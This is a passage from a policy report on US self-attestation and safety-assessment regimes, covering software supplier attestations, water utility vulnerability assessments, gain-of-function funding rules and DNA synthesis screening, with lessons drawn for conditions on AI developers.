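Davies's objection was different and would apply even if assessments were free. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment describes a company at one moment. She also complained that the programme did not address how to protect a manufacturing line. Both points are fair, but a self-assessment has the same limits and is also less reliable.

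A cheaper alternative would be for the department to assess a random sample of contractors itself each year and publish how inaccurate their reported scores were. Small firms would pay nothing unless they were chosen, and any contractor could be visited. The department already has a centre that does such assessments, but it would need far more staff to make the chance of a visit high enough to matter.

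The largest AI developers could easily pay a bill of $593,800, so the objection to cost that led the department to suspend outside assessments would matter little for them. The shortage of assessors would be a more serious problem. In the five years after the department set up the programme, The Cyber AB authorised 92 firms to check a list of requirements that NIST had already published. AI assessors would need rarer skills, and they would first have to agree on what to check.

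## Secure-development attestations required of software suppliers

From 2024, companies that sold software to US federal agencies had to attest to how they built and tested their products. That is closer to an AI developer's daily work than guarding the government's information, which defence contractors had to score themselves on. The government dropped the general requirement in January 2026, apparently without publishing any measure of its effect on suppliers.

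### From the SolarWinds breach to a signed form

In December 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Thousands of customers, including several federal agencies, installed the update because it came from a supplier they trusted. Even an agency that ran its own network well could have let the attackers in.

President Biden issued Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. It directed NIST to describe secure ways of developing software, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow NIST's guidance. In September 2022, OMB's memo *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18) told agencies to use software only from producers that could attest to secure practices. The rule applied to software developed or substantially revised after the memo's date, and to services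 that the supplier updates continuously.

Agencies were supposed to collect attestations for critical software, such as operating systems and security tools, by 11 June 2023, and for everything else by 14 September. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had not finished the standard form it had to write. Two days before the first deadline, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) moved the deadlines to three and six months after the form's approval. CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024), and the deadlines became 11 June and 11 September. Suppliers of critical software therefore had until three years after the executive order to sign.

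In the 2023 update, OMB also exempted software that anyone can get for free, such as web browsers, because its users "have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer". Agencies still had to assess the risk of using it, but without the supplier's help. OMB thus conceded that the condition worked only where the government was a paying customer.

### What the signer claimed about finding and fixing flaws

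The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contain the full text. The signer declared that, to the best of his or her knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of a list of practices. Many protect the place where software is built from the kind of attack that SolarWinds suffered, for example by separating development systems from one another and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Another group covers vulnerabilities in the product, and its wording gave suppliers considerable discretion.

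| The signer declared that the company | The statement could still be true if |
|---|---|
| Uses automated tools or comparable processes to check for vulnerabilities, continually and before each release | The checks kept finding serious flaws |
| Has a policy or process to address the vulnerabilities it discovers before release | The policy allowed it to release a product with known flaws |
| Accepts reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders and addresses them in a timely fashion, within any deadlines in its own policies | It took months over a repair and considered that timely |

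A signer could therefore be truthful about the company's procedures while its product remained dangerous. The practice in NIST's framework closest to a safety analysis is threat modelling, in which developers work out how somebody might attack a product and how serious the result would be. The form's appendix, which matches each declaration to NIST's practices, includes a review of the software's design but not threat modelling.

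The company did not have to attach any evidence. CISA estimated that completing the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. One signature could cover every product a company made, and it also covered future versions until the company told its customers that its practices had changed. Anyone who wilfully gave false information risked prosecution.

A supplier that could not sign honestly could instead list the practices it did not follow, explain what it was doing about the risks in the meantime and submit a plan for adopting the missing practices. If this satisfied the agency, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension; otherwise it had to stop. This route went further than the low scores that defence contractors could report, because an admission came with a schedule for repair. A supplier could also submit an assessment by an approved outside firm, in which case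 nobody at the company had to sign. OMB told agencies to keep the admissions and plans from being posted publicly, and CISA's instructions did the same for the outside assessments.

### What is known about numbers, use and effects

Suppliers seem to have been badly prepared. *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* (Mistry, 2024) reports a survey of more than 100 security professionals at a conference about a month before the first deadline. Fewer than one in five of the affected companies were ready, and 65 per cent of respondents had never heard of Executive Order 14028. Mistry is an executive at Lineaje, which ran the survey and sells tools for securing software supply chains. The respondents may also not have known what their legal departments were doing. Still, many health-care providers had not known about their duty either.

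Agencies prepared close to the deadline. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024), which gave its buyers a procedure for collecting the attestation forms, was signed on 31 May, 11 days before the deadline for critical software. Agencies began requiring the forms that June, according to *Policy Patches*, an update from the law firm Wiley. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024) reports that Shon Lyublanovits, who led CISA's supply-chain work, described the approach as "crawl, walk, run".

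OMB had planned to count the products that did not meet the requirements, and the extensions and waivers in force at each agency. In January 2025, OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) mentioned new metrics for tracking agencies' progress. Neither OMB nor CISA appears to have published how many suppliers signed, how many admitted that they could not, or whether any agency stopped using a product as a result. A government catalogue lists the database of forms, CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, as non-public.

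A commentary on Federal News Network urged OMB to count how often agencies asked suppliers for data on where their code came from, and not to let CISA judge the scheme by the number of PDF forms it received.

The secrecy also prevented a better test of whether attestations changed suppliers' practice. Public databases record software vulnerabilities whether or not the supplier has signed an attestation. If researchers had known who signed and when, they could have compared how quickly those suppliers fixed known flaws before and after signing, and compared them with companies that had no federal customers. No such study seems to exist, so the effect on developers' practice is unknown.

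### The plan to check the forms

Until 2025 nobody checked attestations centrally. Agencies were expected to do their own review, and the public did not see the results, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An agency that wanted to challenge an attestation needed people who understood how software companies work, and several agencies might be buying the same product.

Four days before leaving office, President Biden tried to change this. The White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), his executive order of 16 January, complained that some suppliers committed themselves to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". It gave no names or numbers, but the complaint matches the gap in the form's wording. The order set out a sequence of checks:

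1. OMB would recommend contract language, and the agencies that write federal purchasing rules would take steps to adopt it. Suppliers would have to give CISA their attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers.
2. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and continuously test a sample against the evidence.
3. If a form or its evidence fell short, CISA would notify the supplier and the agency that had bought the software. The supplier would have a chance to reply.
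4. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results of the tests, naming the supplier and the version of the software. The order encouraged the director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

The plan would have filled gaps in the health-record scheme, which collected no evidence, and in the defence audits, which named no companies. In the first section's model, sampling would have raised q, the chance of detection, and publication would have increased the penalty for being caught. Publication would also have raised d, the loss from exposure, for honest suppliers that still had flaws to report. The order would have limited that loss because it did not propose to publish the evidence itself.

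None of this took effect. On 6 June 2025 President Trump deleted the whole passage through the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He kept NIST's work on guidance for secure development but dropped the plan to verify that suppliers followed good practice. The original duty to collect forms remained in force for the time being. Many companies took the deletion as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Suppliers may therefore have begun to relax months before the requirement formally ended.

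### The withdrawal and the argument over it

On 23 January 2026 OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded both earlier memos. Each agency now decides what assurance to seek from suppliers. It may still use the form and may require suppliers to provide a list of a product's components on request, but it doesn't have to do either.

OMB gave three reasons. It called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It argued that a uniform policy had diverted agencies from requirements suited to their own needs. It also said the policy had not addressed insecure hardware.

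The word "unproven" is fair because the government had published no evidence that the forms improved anything, although the administration had itself cancelled the sampling that might have supplied some. The complaint about uniformity is weaker, because the 2022 memo already let agencies go beyond the form and demand outside assessments and technical evidence for critical products. OMB had a point about hardware, but that was a reason to extend the policy.

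Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* responded to the concern about burden on behalf of SAFECode, an industry body for secure software development where he is executive director. SAFECode had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". Its main concern had been that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. A supplier could sign once for the whole government, and agencies did not have to use scarce expertise to write their own requirements. Lipner expected separate agency rules to take up time that suppliers could have used to make software safer. Morrison Foerster's *OMB relaxes federal contractor software attestation requirements* (2026) also predicted more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

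Lipner, defending the condition, says that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and that attesting put little burden on suppliers because they did not have to write a document describing their process. If he is right, however, the condition added little at the companies best placed to comply, and the buyer got no analysis to read. Any real gain would have come from companies without a mature programme. Those companies also faced a real burden, and SAFECode's experience is little evidence about them.

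### Whether a practice outlasts the condition

The withdrawal would matter less if suppliers kept up the practices they had attested to. Some probably will, because removing automated vulnerability checks from a release process would take extra work. Suppliers had promised to tell agencies if they stopped following the practices, but OMB's 2026 memo does not mention forms already signed, so it is unclear whether that promise still binds them. Without a record of what suppliers did before 2024, it will be hard to tell how much of any change in their practices has lasted.

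Better evidence comes from employment rules for federal contractors. A 1965 executive order required larger contractors to take steps to recruit and promote members of minority groups. Each had to write an affirmative action programme that compared its workforce with the pool of qualified workers, identified shortfalls and set goals. This self-assessment was tied to public money, and companies moved in and out of the rule as they won and lost contracts.

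The economist Conrad Miller used those movements in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017). Employers report the racial make-up of each workplace to the government every year, along with whether it belongs to a federal contractor. Because workplaces came under the rule and left it in different years, Miller could separate the rule's effect from general changes in the labour market. In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. After it left, the share kept rising at about the same pace.

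Miller attributes this partly to better hiring methods. An employer that has to find qualified Black applicants has a reason to improve how it screens everybody, and once it has paid for better screening it has no reason to go back to its old methods. A temporary condition can have a lasting effect by getting companies to pay a one-off cost they would otherwise have avoided.

In 2016, however, the Government Accountability Office found that about 85 per cent of the contractor workplaces chosen for review had not submitted their written programme within the 30 days allowed. Contractors were supposed to have the document ready, so many of them may have written or updated it only when an official asked. The audit came more than a decade after the period Miller studied, and a late submission does not show that the programme was missing. Still, the two findings together suggest that a condition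 can change what companies do even when they neglect the analysis it requires. The threat of a review, or the wish to keep a contract, may have mattered more than the written programme.

This evidence applies only partly to software. The companies Miller studied were no longer covered by a rule that still applied to others, and many could expect to bid for federal work again. OMB, by contrast, ended the government-wide attestation requirement for every supplier at once. Hiring is also easier to measure than the quality of security work. The defence contractors that kept seeking certification after the 2026 suspension are a closer match in subject, but their underlying security duties had not ended.

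If suppliers keep up good practice after agencies drop the attestation form, the form's effect will be harder to measure later. A researcher might find no difference between suppliers to agencies that kept the form and suppliers to agencies that dropped it, and wrongly conclude that the form never had any effect.

Some kinds of work are also more likely than others to continue after a condition ends. Automated tests resemble Miller's hiring methods, since most of the cost comes at the start and the company benefits from using them again. A study of how a new product could harm people has to be done largely from scratch each time, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. An AI developer released from a condition might well keep using its test software but stop writing these studies.

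## Vulnerability assessments by US water utilities, and who may see them

The government kept software suppliers' attestations private, although the forms contained little that an attacker could use. Water utilities have a better reason for secrecy, because their assessments describe how somebody could poison or cut off their customers' supply. In 2002 Congress required utilities to write these assessments and send them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and made officials who leaked one liable to prison. In 2018 Congress replaced that law with one under which utilities keep their assessments and only certify that they have done them. Most utilities are local monopolies with no competitors, so the case for secrecy rests mainly on security.

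### What the 2002 law required

Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covered every community water system serving more than 3,300 people, about 8,400 systems according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Under the text in the U.S. Code, *Terrorist and other intentional acts* (2015), each system had to examine its pipes, physical barriers, treatment and storage facilities, computer systems, chemicals and operations. EPA guidance told utilities to estimate how likely an attack was, judge their existing defences and write a prioritised plan to reduce the risk. An assessment that followed the guidance was therefore a full safety analysis, but only for deliberate attacks.

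The largest systems had to finish first. They also received most of the money.

| People served | Deadline | Federal help | Submitted by September 2004 | Still missing in September 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 31 March 2003 | Direct grants | 100% | None |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 31 December 2003 | Training and technical assistance | 98% | None |
| 3,301 to 49,999 | 30 June 2004 | Training and technical assistance | 88% | 28 of 7,613 |

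The 2004 figures come from *Statement of Benjamin H. Grumbles* (2004), testimony to Congress by the EPA's acting head of water. The 2014 figures come from the EPA's *Information Collection Request for Title IV* (2014). Each utility also had to certify, within six months of finishing the assessment, that it had an emergency response plan based on the findings.

### What the duty, the grants and the secrecy each contributed

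The legal duty was probably the main reason utilities wrote the assessments. Medium-sized utilities received no direct grants for the work, yet almost all of them had submitted an assessment nine months after their deadline. Small utilities were slower, but more than 99 per cent eventually complied. Unlike this duty, the conditions in the previous sections applied only to organisations that wanted the money, and none of them achieved such complete submission.

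The grants subsidized work that the law required anyway. Grumbles put the direct grants at $51 million for 399 utilities, or about $128,000 each, while the EPA's inspector general gives a total of $53 million. Small and medium-sized utilities shared $20 million to $21 million in training and assistance, or roughly $2,600 for each of the more than 8,000 systems.

Most of the large utilities' grant money went to consultants, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Survey Results on Information Used by Water Utilities to Conduct Vulnerability Assessments* (2004). Of the 16 utilities surveyed, 15 had hired a consultant, and at the smallest, the water plant superintendent did the work. The money therefore seems to have affected who did the assessments, and perhaps how quickly, more than whether they were done.

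The effect of confidentiality is harder to isolate, because every utility that had to submit an assessment also had the protection. The same survey offers a hint that confidentiality matters. Government auditors asked 22 utilities to take part, and six refused because they feared that the public would see their answers. They refused even though the auditors had left out questions about specific weaknesses, in case somebody obtained the replies under the federal public-records law. But the survey was voluntary and the assessments were compulsory, so some of the six may simply have wanted to avoid extra work.

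The law's size limits would allow a better test. A researcher could estimate the effect of the duty by comparing utilities just above and just below 3,300 customers, and the effect of the grants by comparing those on either side of 100,000. No such study appears to exist. Because of the confidentiality rules, an outside researcher could have compared only the number and timing of the assessments, not their quality.

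### How the law protected the assessments

The law and the protocol that the EPA wrote under it protected each assessment from the day it left the utility:

1. The utility generally sent the document by courier to a secure receiving site. The protocol set rules for storing, copying, discussing and destroying it.
2. The federal public-records law did not apply to the assessment or to any information derived from it. The public could learn only which utility had certified an assessment and when.
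3. Only people whom the EPA's Administrator had designated could read an assessment. The protocol had procedures for investigating and training them first.
4. A designated person who knowingly or recklessly revealed the contents faced up to a year in prison, a fine or both, and would lose any federal job.
5. State and local governments could not demand a copy merely because the utility had to send one to the EPA.

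There were three main exceptions. The EPA could use an assessment to enforce the law, a designated federal employee could discuss one with state or local officials, and nobody could use the law to withhold information from Congress.

The protection covered only what the EPA held. The statute has no provision on lawsuits against a utility or on a resident's request for the utility's own copy under state law. In the first section's model, the protection reduced the part of the exposure cost d that comes from leaks and left the part that comes from lawsuits largely unchanged.

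### Doubts about quality that the inspector general could not settle

In September 2003, with thousands of assessments still to come, the EPA's inspector general warned that the first 400 or so might not have served their purpose. *EPA Needs to Assess the Quality of Vulnerability Assessments* (2003) drew on interviews with security experts, utility staff and officials, and on the training and guidance that utilities had received. The inspector general's staff had not read the assessments.

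The interviews suggested that utilities were concentrating on vandals, criminals and disgruntled employees, although Congress had passed the law because of terrorism. Neither Congress nor the EPA had set a minimum threat that every utility must consider. The most widely taught method had managers define the threat according to their own operational, legal and financial limits, so a utility could leave out an attack because it could not afford to defend against it. One utility's contractor had discouraged it from considering terrorism. The inspector general also feared that assessments would neglect the distribution pipes, which many experts considered the easiest part to attack. The method came from nuclear security, and nuclear sites have no long networks of pipes under public streets.

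Secrecy may have contributed to these faults. EPA officials had compiled a report on the contaminants attackers might use but considered it too sensitive to share with utility managers. An official at the industry's research foundation complained that utilities had to assess threats without credible information about them.

The EPA disputed much of this. Its head of water, Tracy Mehan, replied that utilities could consult detailed appendices on contamination threats, and that most large ones had. He said the water industry and other experts had wanted each utility to choose which threats to assess, partly because the FBI's local offices had better information than its headquarters. That is a reasonable argument for local judgement, but it does not explain why there was no minimum.

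Reading the assessments was the quickest way to settle the disagreement. Mehan wrote that staff with top-secret clearance had already reviewed some from large utilities, but that he could brief the inspector general on the results only after the Administrator had designated the inspector general's staff. The law guaranteed access for Congress but not for the agency's own auditor. The published report therefore includes the auditors' suspicions and the agency's reply, but no results from the review that could have shown who was right.

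The EPA later planned to check a statistically representative sample, but the results do not appear to be public. In January 2005, six months after the last deadline, the inspector general reported that utilities' computerised control systems "may be susceptible to attacks", according to WaterWorld's *Utility computer systems susceptible to cyber attack, EPA inspector reports* (2005). Every utility was supposed to have assessed its computer systems. The law did not require utilities to fix the problems they found, so the assessments may have identified this one. Grumbles told Congress that many were asking, "we have identified our weaknesses, now what do we do?" In the inspector general's survey, 14 of the 16 utilities had completed the assessment and only one had finished its security improvements.

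The EPA also had trouble using what it had collected. Grumbles said that combined figures on the sector's weaknesses could help set priorities for research and spending, but the EPA had to designate people before it could share anything derived from the assessments. The assessments covered systems that together served more than 230 million people, yet a utility could not learn from the EPA which faults were most common.

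### The 2018 law: certify and keep the document

Congress rewrote the requirement in America's Water Infrastructure Act of October 2018. Utilities of the same size must now produce a risk and resilience assessment, which covers natural hazards as well as attacks.

| | 2002 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| What the EPA receives | The assessment and a certification | A certification only |
| Risks covered | Deliberate attacks | Deliberate attacks and natural hazards |
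| How often | Once | Review at least every five years |
| Where the EPA can read it | At its own secure site | At the utility |

The change fixed one clear fault, which was that the old law required utilities to do the assessment only once (EPA, 2019). It also removed the risk of one leak exposing thousands of utilities. The EPA now tells utilities not to send in their assessments and to keep them in a secure place for at least five years. According to EPA's *America's Water Infrastructure Act*, the agency prescribes no method or standard for the assessments. In 2019 the EPA told utilities how to request the return of assessments they had submitted under the old law.

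The EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that about 19 per cent of systems missed the first round's deadlines, which fell in 2020 and 2021. The 2004 figures look better, but Grumbles was counting some months after each deadline, and the new round coincided with the pandemic. The inspector general also found that the EPA updated its threat information in response to more frequent cyberattacks only after the deadlines for large and medium-sized utilities had passed. Those utilities did not have to revise their assessments until the next round.

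A certification duty with no money attached depends heavily on inspection. In the first section's model, a company caught pretending lost both the payment V and the penalty F, but a water utility has no payment to lose. With the exposure cost at its lower value of 1, a utility does better by working honestly only if 5q exceeds 1.9, so the EPA would have to catch about 38 per cent of pretenders, compared with 19 per cent for a funder that could take back its money. The numbers are invented, but when there is no payment to withdraw, the penalty for a false certificate clearly has to be larger or inspections more frequent.

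### What inspectors have found since 2023

When inspectors began to look at the assessments in person, they found that more than 70 per cent of the systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law, according to EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024). Some had assessments or emergency plans with whole sections missing, and others had not considered the resilience of their computer systems. Inspectors also found utilities that had never changed default passwords, shared a single login among all staff or let former employees keep their access.

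The EPA did not give the number of inspections or explain how it chose the utilities. If inspectors went first to systems they already suspected, the rate for all utilities could be much lower. The finding still shows that many utilities had certified assessments that were incomplete, or had not certified at all.

The EPA has rarely acted against utilities under this part of the law. It took just over 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and May 2024, some of them for failing to certify. About 9,930 systems have to certify in the 2025–2026 round, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle*, so roughly one in a hundred faced action in about four years. Knowingly giving a false certificate is a crime, but inspectors have to visit before they can discover one.

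The EPA has since reported more about its help to utilities than about their compliance, and it does not appear to have published a newer violation rate. In 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 drinking-water and wastewater systems and worked with them on repairs, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. The second round of assessments was due by the end of June 2026, and the smallest utilities' emergency plans are due by 31 December.

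Attackers hit water systems in several states in the summer of 2026. The EPA had earlier tried to tighten supervision with a 2023 order on cybersecurity, but withdrew it after Republican-led states and industry groups sued (SEJ (2026), *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect*). On 5 August 2026 the American Water Works Association asked Congress for money, training and an independent body that would write minimum requirements under EPA oversight (AWWA (2026)). Five days later, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities. Republicans and the industry have long opposed such standards (Willson (2026), *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). By November, utilities in 26 states were getting free outside help with cybersecurity (Geller (2026), *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity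 help*).

Federal money could support the assessments better than it does. The EPA cannot tell how much of the $3.8 billion it allocated through state loan funds in 2022 and 2023 went to projects that improve resilience (WaterWorld's *EPA OIG flags gaps in tracking drinking water security investments*). So it cannot tell whether utilities spent the money on the weaknesses they had found in their assessments. FEMA, by contrast, reads a county's disaster plan before it pays for flood defences.

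### Ways to protect an analysis and still check it

As in the first section's model, secrecy makes an assessment easier to write frankly but can let a poor one go unnoticed. It also stops utilities from learning from each other's assessments, even though many have similar equipment and face the same attackers. The 2002 law gave the EPA everything it needed to judge the quality of assessments but made it hard for the agency to tell anyone what it found. Under the 2018 law there is less to leak, but the EPA learns almost nothing about an assessment's quality until it sends someone to inspect it.

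On-site inspection lets an official read the whole document without a central archive. The inspector can also compare the document with the plant, which is how the EPA found the unchanged passwords. The drawback is that the EPA would need about 2,000 inspections a year to see every system once in each five-year round. A random sample would be cheaper, as with defence contractors, and would give a reliable national failure rate, which the current figure is not.

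The government could also publish summaries. An attacker would learn very little about any one utility from a count of how many of the 8,400 had weak computer security. The Defense Department's inspector general did something similar in audits that did not name the contractors. The 2002 law made such summaries difficult to publish because it protected all information derived from an assessment, but Congress could have exempted combined figures.

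A trusted reviewer can read secret documents and report a judgement without revealing the details. The EPA's cleared staff read the assessments in 2003, but they worked for the agency whose guidance was in question. An auditor with a guaranteed right of access and permission to publish a general verdict would have been more convincing. Funders of AI developers could write that right of access into the contract, so that the auditor would not need the agency's permission after a dispute had begun.

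In November 2002 Congress created another model, the programme for protected critical infrastructure information. A company that voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of important systems can ask for this status. If officials grant it, federal and state public-records laws no longer apply to the submission, regulators may not use it against the company, and litigants may not use it directly in civil cases without the company's written consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith. The department can still issue general warnings based on the information if it conceals the source. The programme therefore addresses lawsuits and shared learning, which the water law handled badly.

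It would be a poor fit for a funding condition, however. The protection is for voluntary submissions, and an analysis that a company must hand over to get paid may not count as voluntary. A funder that could not use the analysis against the company would also struggle to penalise a bad one, so q would fall along with d. For AI, a funder could instead protect only the passages that would help an attacker, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard. A finding that a product gives its users dangerous advice is mostly useful to those users, so keeping it secret would mainly protect the developer.

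## Risk assessments for federally funded pathogen research and DNA orders

Water utilities had to assess their weaknesses whether or not they received a grant, but most US rules on risky biological research apply only to people who take federal money. A privately funded laboratory can therefore often do the same work without writing the same analysis. The government has also tried to use grants to influence companies that receive none, by restricting where the researchers it funds may buy synthetic DNA.

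### How the dual-use rules work

Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results somebody could misuse to cause harm. Two experiments on avian influenza, published in 2012, prompted a series of US policies. The first, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), began regular reviews of federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy added oversight by research institutions. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the process:

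1. The researcher identifies work that may be of concern, using a list of pathogens and a list of types of experiment.
2. The institution assesses the risk and writes a plan to reduce it.
3. The funding agency reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.
4. Agencies regularly send the White House a list of the projects.

The assessment and the plan together form a safety analysis. An official at the funding agency reads the plan, much as FEMA's reviewers read a county's disaster plan.

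In 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. In 2017 HHS replaced the pause with an extra review of the riskiest proposals. Its agencies had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. A group of specialists assessed each referred project against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The funding agency did not have to follow the group's advice.

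### Three reviews in about five years

By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals. Two were influenza projects that NIH had first funded in 2013, then paused, and allowed to continue after the review. The review requirement changed the third project. The group judged it acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH was more cautious and funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that the review did not cover.

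Three is few compared with the 21 projects in the earlier pause, although the two definitions differ and some researchers may have abandoned such work. GAO's main criticism was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so each agency could decide for itself which proposals to refer. HHS therefore could not be sure that it was seeing every project it should, which makes the count of three impossible to interpret.

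The 2017 review also overlapped with other requirements. The two older projects came under the dual-use policies and the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates anyone who holds certain listed pathogens, so their laboratories would have had to write safety plans even without the review. The review added a judgement about whether the work was worth doing.

GAO recommended that HHS define its standard and tell the public who sat on the review group and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not taken either step, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The later audit was more favorable about the quality of the analyses, finding that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risk generally followed US biosafety guidance. But GAO examined procedures, and a sound procedure can still produce a poor assessment. HHS told other federal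 bodies how many higher-risk projects it supported and what it had done about the risks, but it did not report this more widely, so outside scientists had little to check.

### The replacement that the government replaced

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), issued on 6 May 2024, merged the dual-use rules with the pandemic review and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that blamed his predecessor for weak oversight. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and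 Laboratory Biosafety*. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy by then.

In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for the projects that the order covered. OSTP took more than a year to finish the new rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They ban federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks certain dangerous changes in a biological agent, or has a substantial risk of producing them, and could seriously harm society. Work that merely has the potential to produce such changes can still get a grant, after these steps:

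1. The lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before they apply.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. A single government-wide review body reads both and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
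5. After the award, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The new policy addresses some of GAO's complaints. It defines "potential" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it gives no similar definition of "substantial risk". The review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

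It also discourages false "no" answers. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative attestations each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and eligibility for future funding for up to five years. Every award must state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to bring a case under the False Claims Act. The plan for National Science Foundation grants had no comparable provisions.

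However, the ban may make researchers less candid. Under the older dual-use rules, a frank assessment usually led to a plan for reducing the risk. Now a researcher who concludes that a project has a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result makes it ineligible for federal money, while one who sees only "potential" can still be funded. The difference is a matter of judgement, and the researcher who first makes that judgement has an interest in getting the grant. Researchers could also face penalties for failing to recognise and report an unexpected danger, even if the mistake was honest.

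Some infectious-disease experts have a different objection, that the ban will leave the country less ready for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The experts GAO interviewed were evenly split on whether such research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The funding suspension continues until the new reviews are running, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

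### What private money escapes

In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers urged it to find ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. Ten years later, the policy's requirements still depend on who funds the work and where it takes place.

| Who pays, and where | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| A federal grant | An attestation and, for risky work, an assessment, a plan and outside review; a ban on the most dangerous category |
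| A private funder, at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution must check the work against the definitions and report risky projects to its main federal funder every year |
| A private funder, at a company or laboratory with no federal money | Nothing compulsory |

In the second row, the government uses a grant to learn about work it does not fund. The institution must report the project, but the policy only "strongly" encourages it to write a risk-benefit assessment or plan ways of stopping the work. The funder treats the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, which makes honest reporting less risky for the institution but keeps the public from seeing the reports.

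An institution that has trained a committee to review federal projects can also choose to have it review private ones, at little extra cost. The policy urges organisations with no federal funding to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. That warning gives little incentive to a company that never intends to seek such funding. There appears to be no published count of institutions or companies that apply the rules to all their work.

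Some laws apply regardless of who funds the research. A private laboratory that holds a listed pathogen generally has to register with the Select Agent Program, write safety and security plans and accept inspections. But that programme covers only listed pathogens, and the government dropped lists from its funding rules to cover dangerous work on unlisted agents. The policy says in a footnote that stopping all such research would need further action by Congress.

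### Reaching DNA suppliers through their customers

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from private companies. In careful companies, staff or software check each order for sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If they find one, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Private groups developed software to screen orders in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), and the government later added voluntary guidance.

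President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI turned the guidance into a funding condition because officials expected AI tools to make biological misuse easier. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) told research agencies to impose the condition within 180 days. Researchers with federal life-science money could then buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that attested to following the framework. Suppliers had to screen customers and orders to keep selling to these researchers, even though they signed no contract with the government and received no grant.

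The condition did lead suppliers to sign statements of compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* mentions the duty on federally funded buyers and then declares that the company complies. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* contains a similar statement, but adds that the company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members had already agreed to a common screening protocol. The condition may therefore have led that company to do little more than publish the statement. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a think-tank paper, reports that many suppliers already screened voluntarily, helped by free software.

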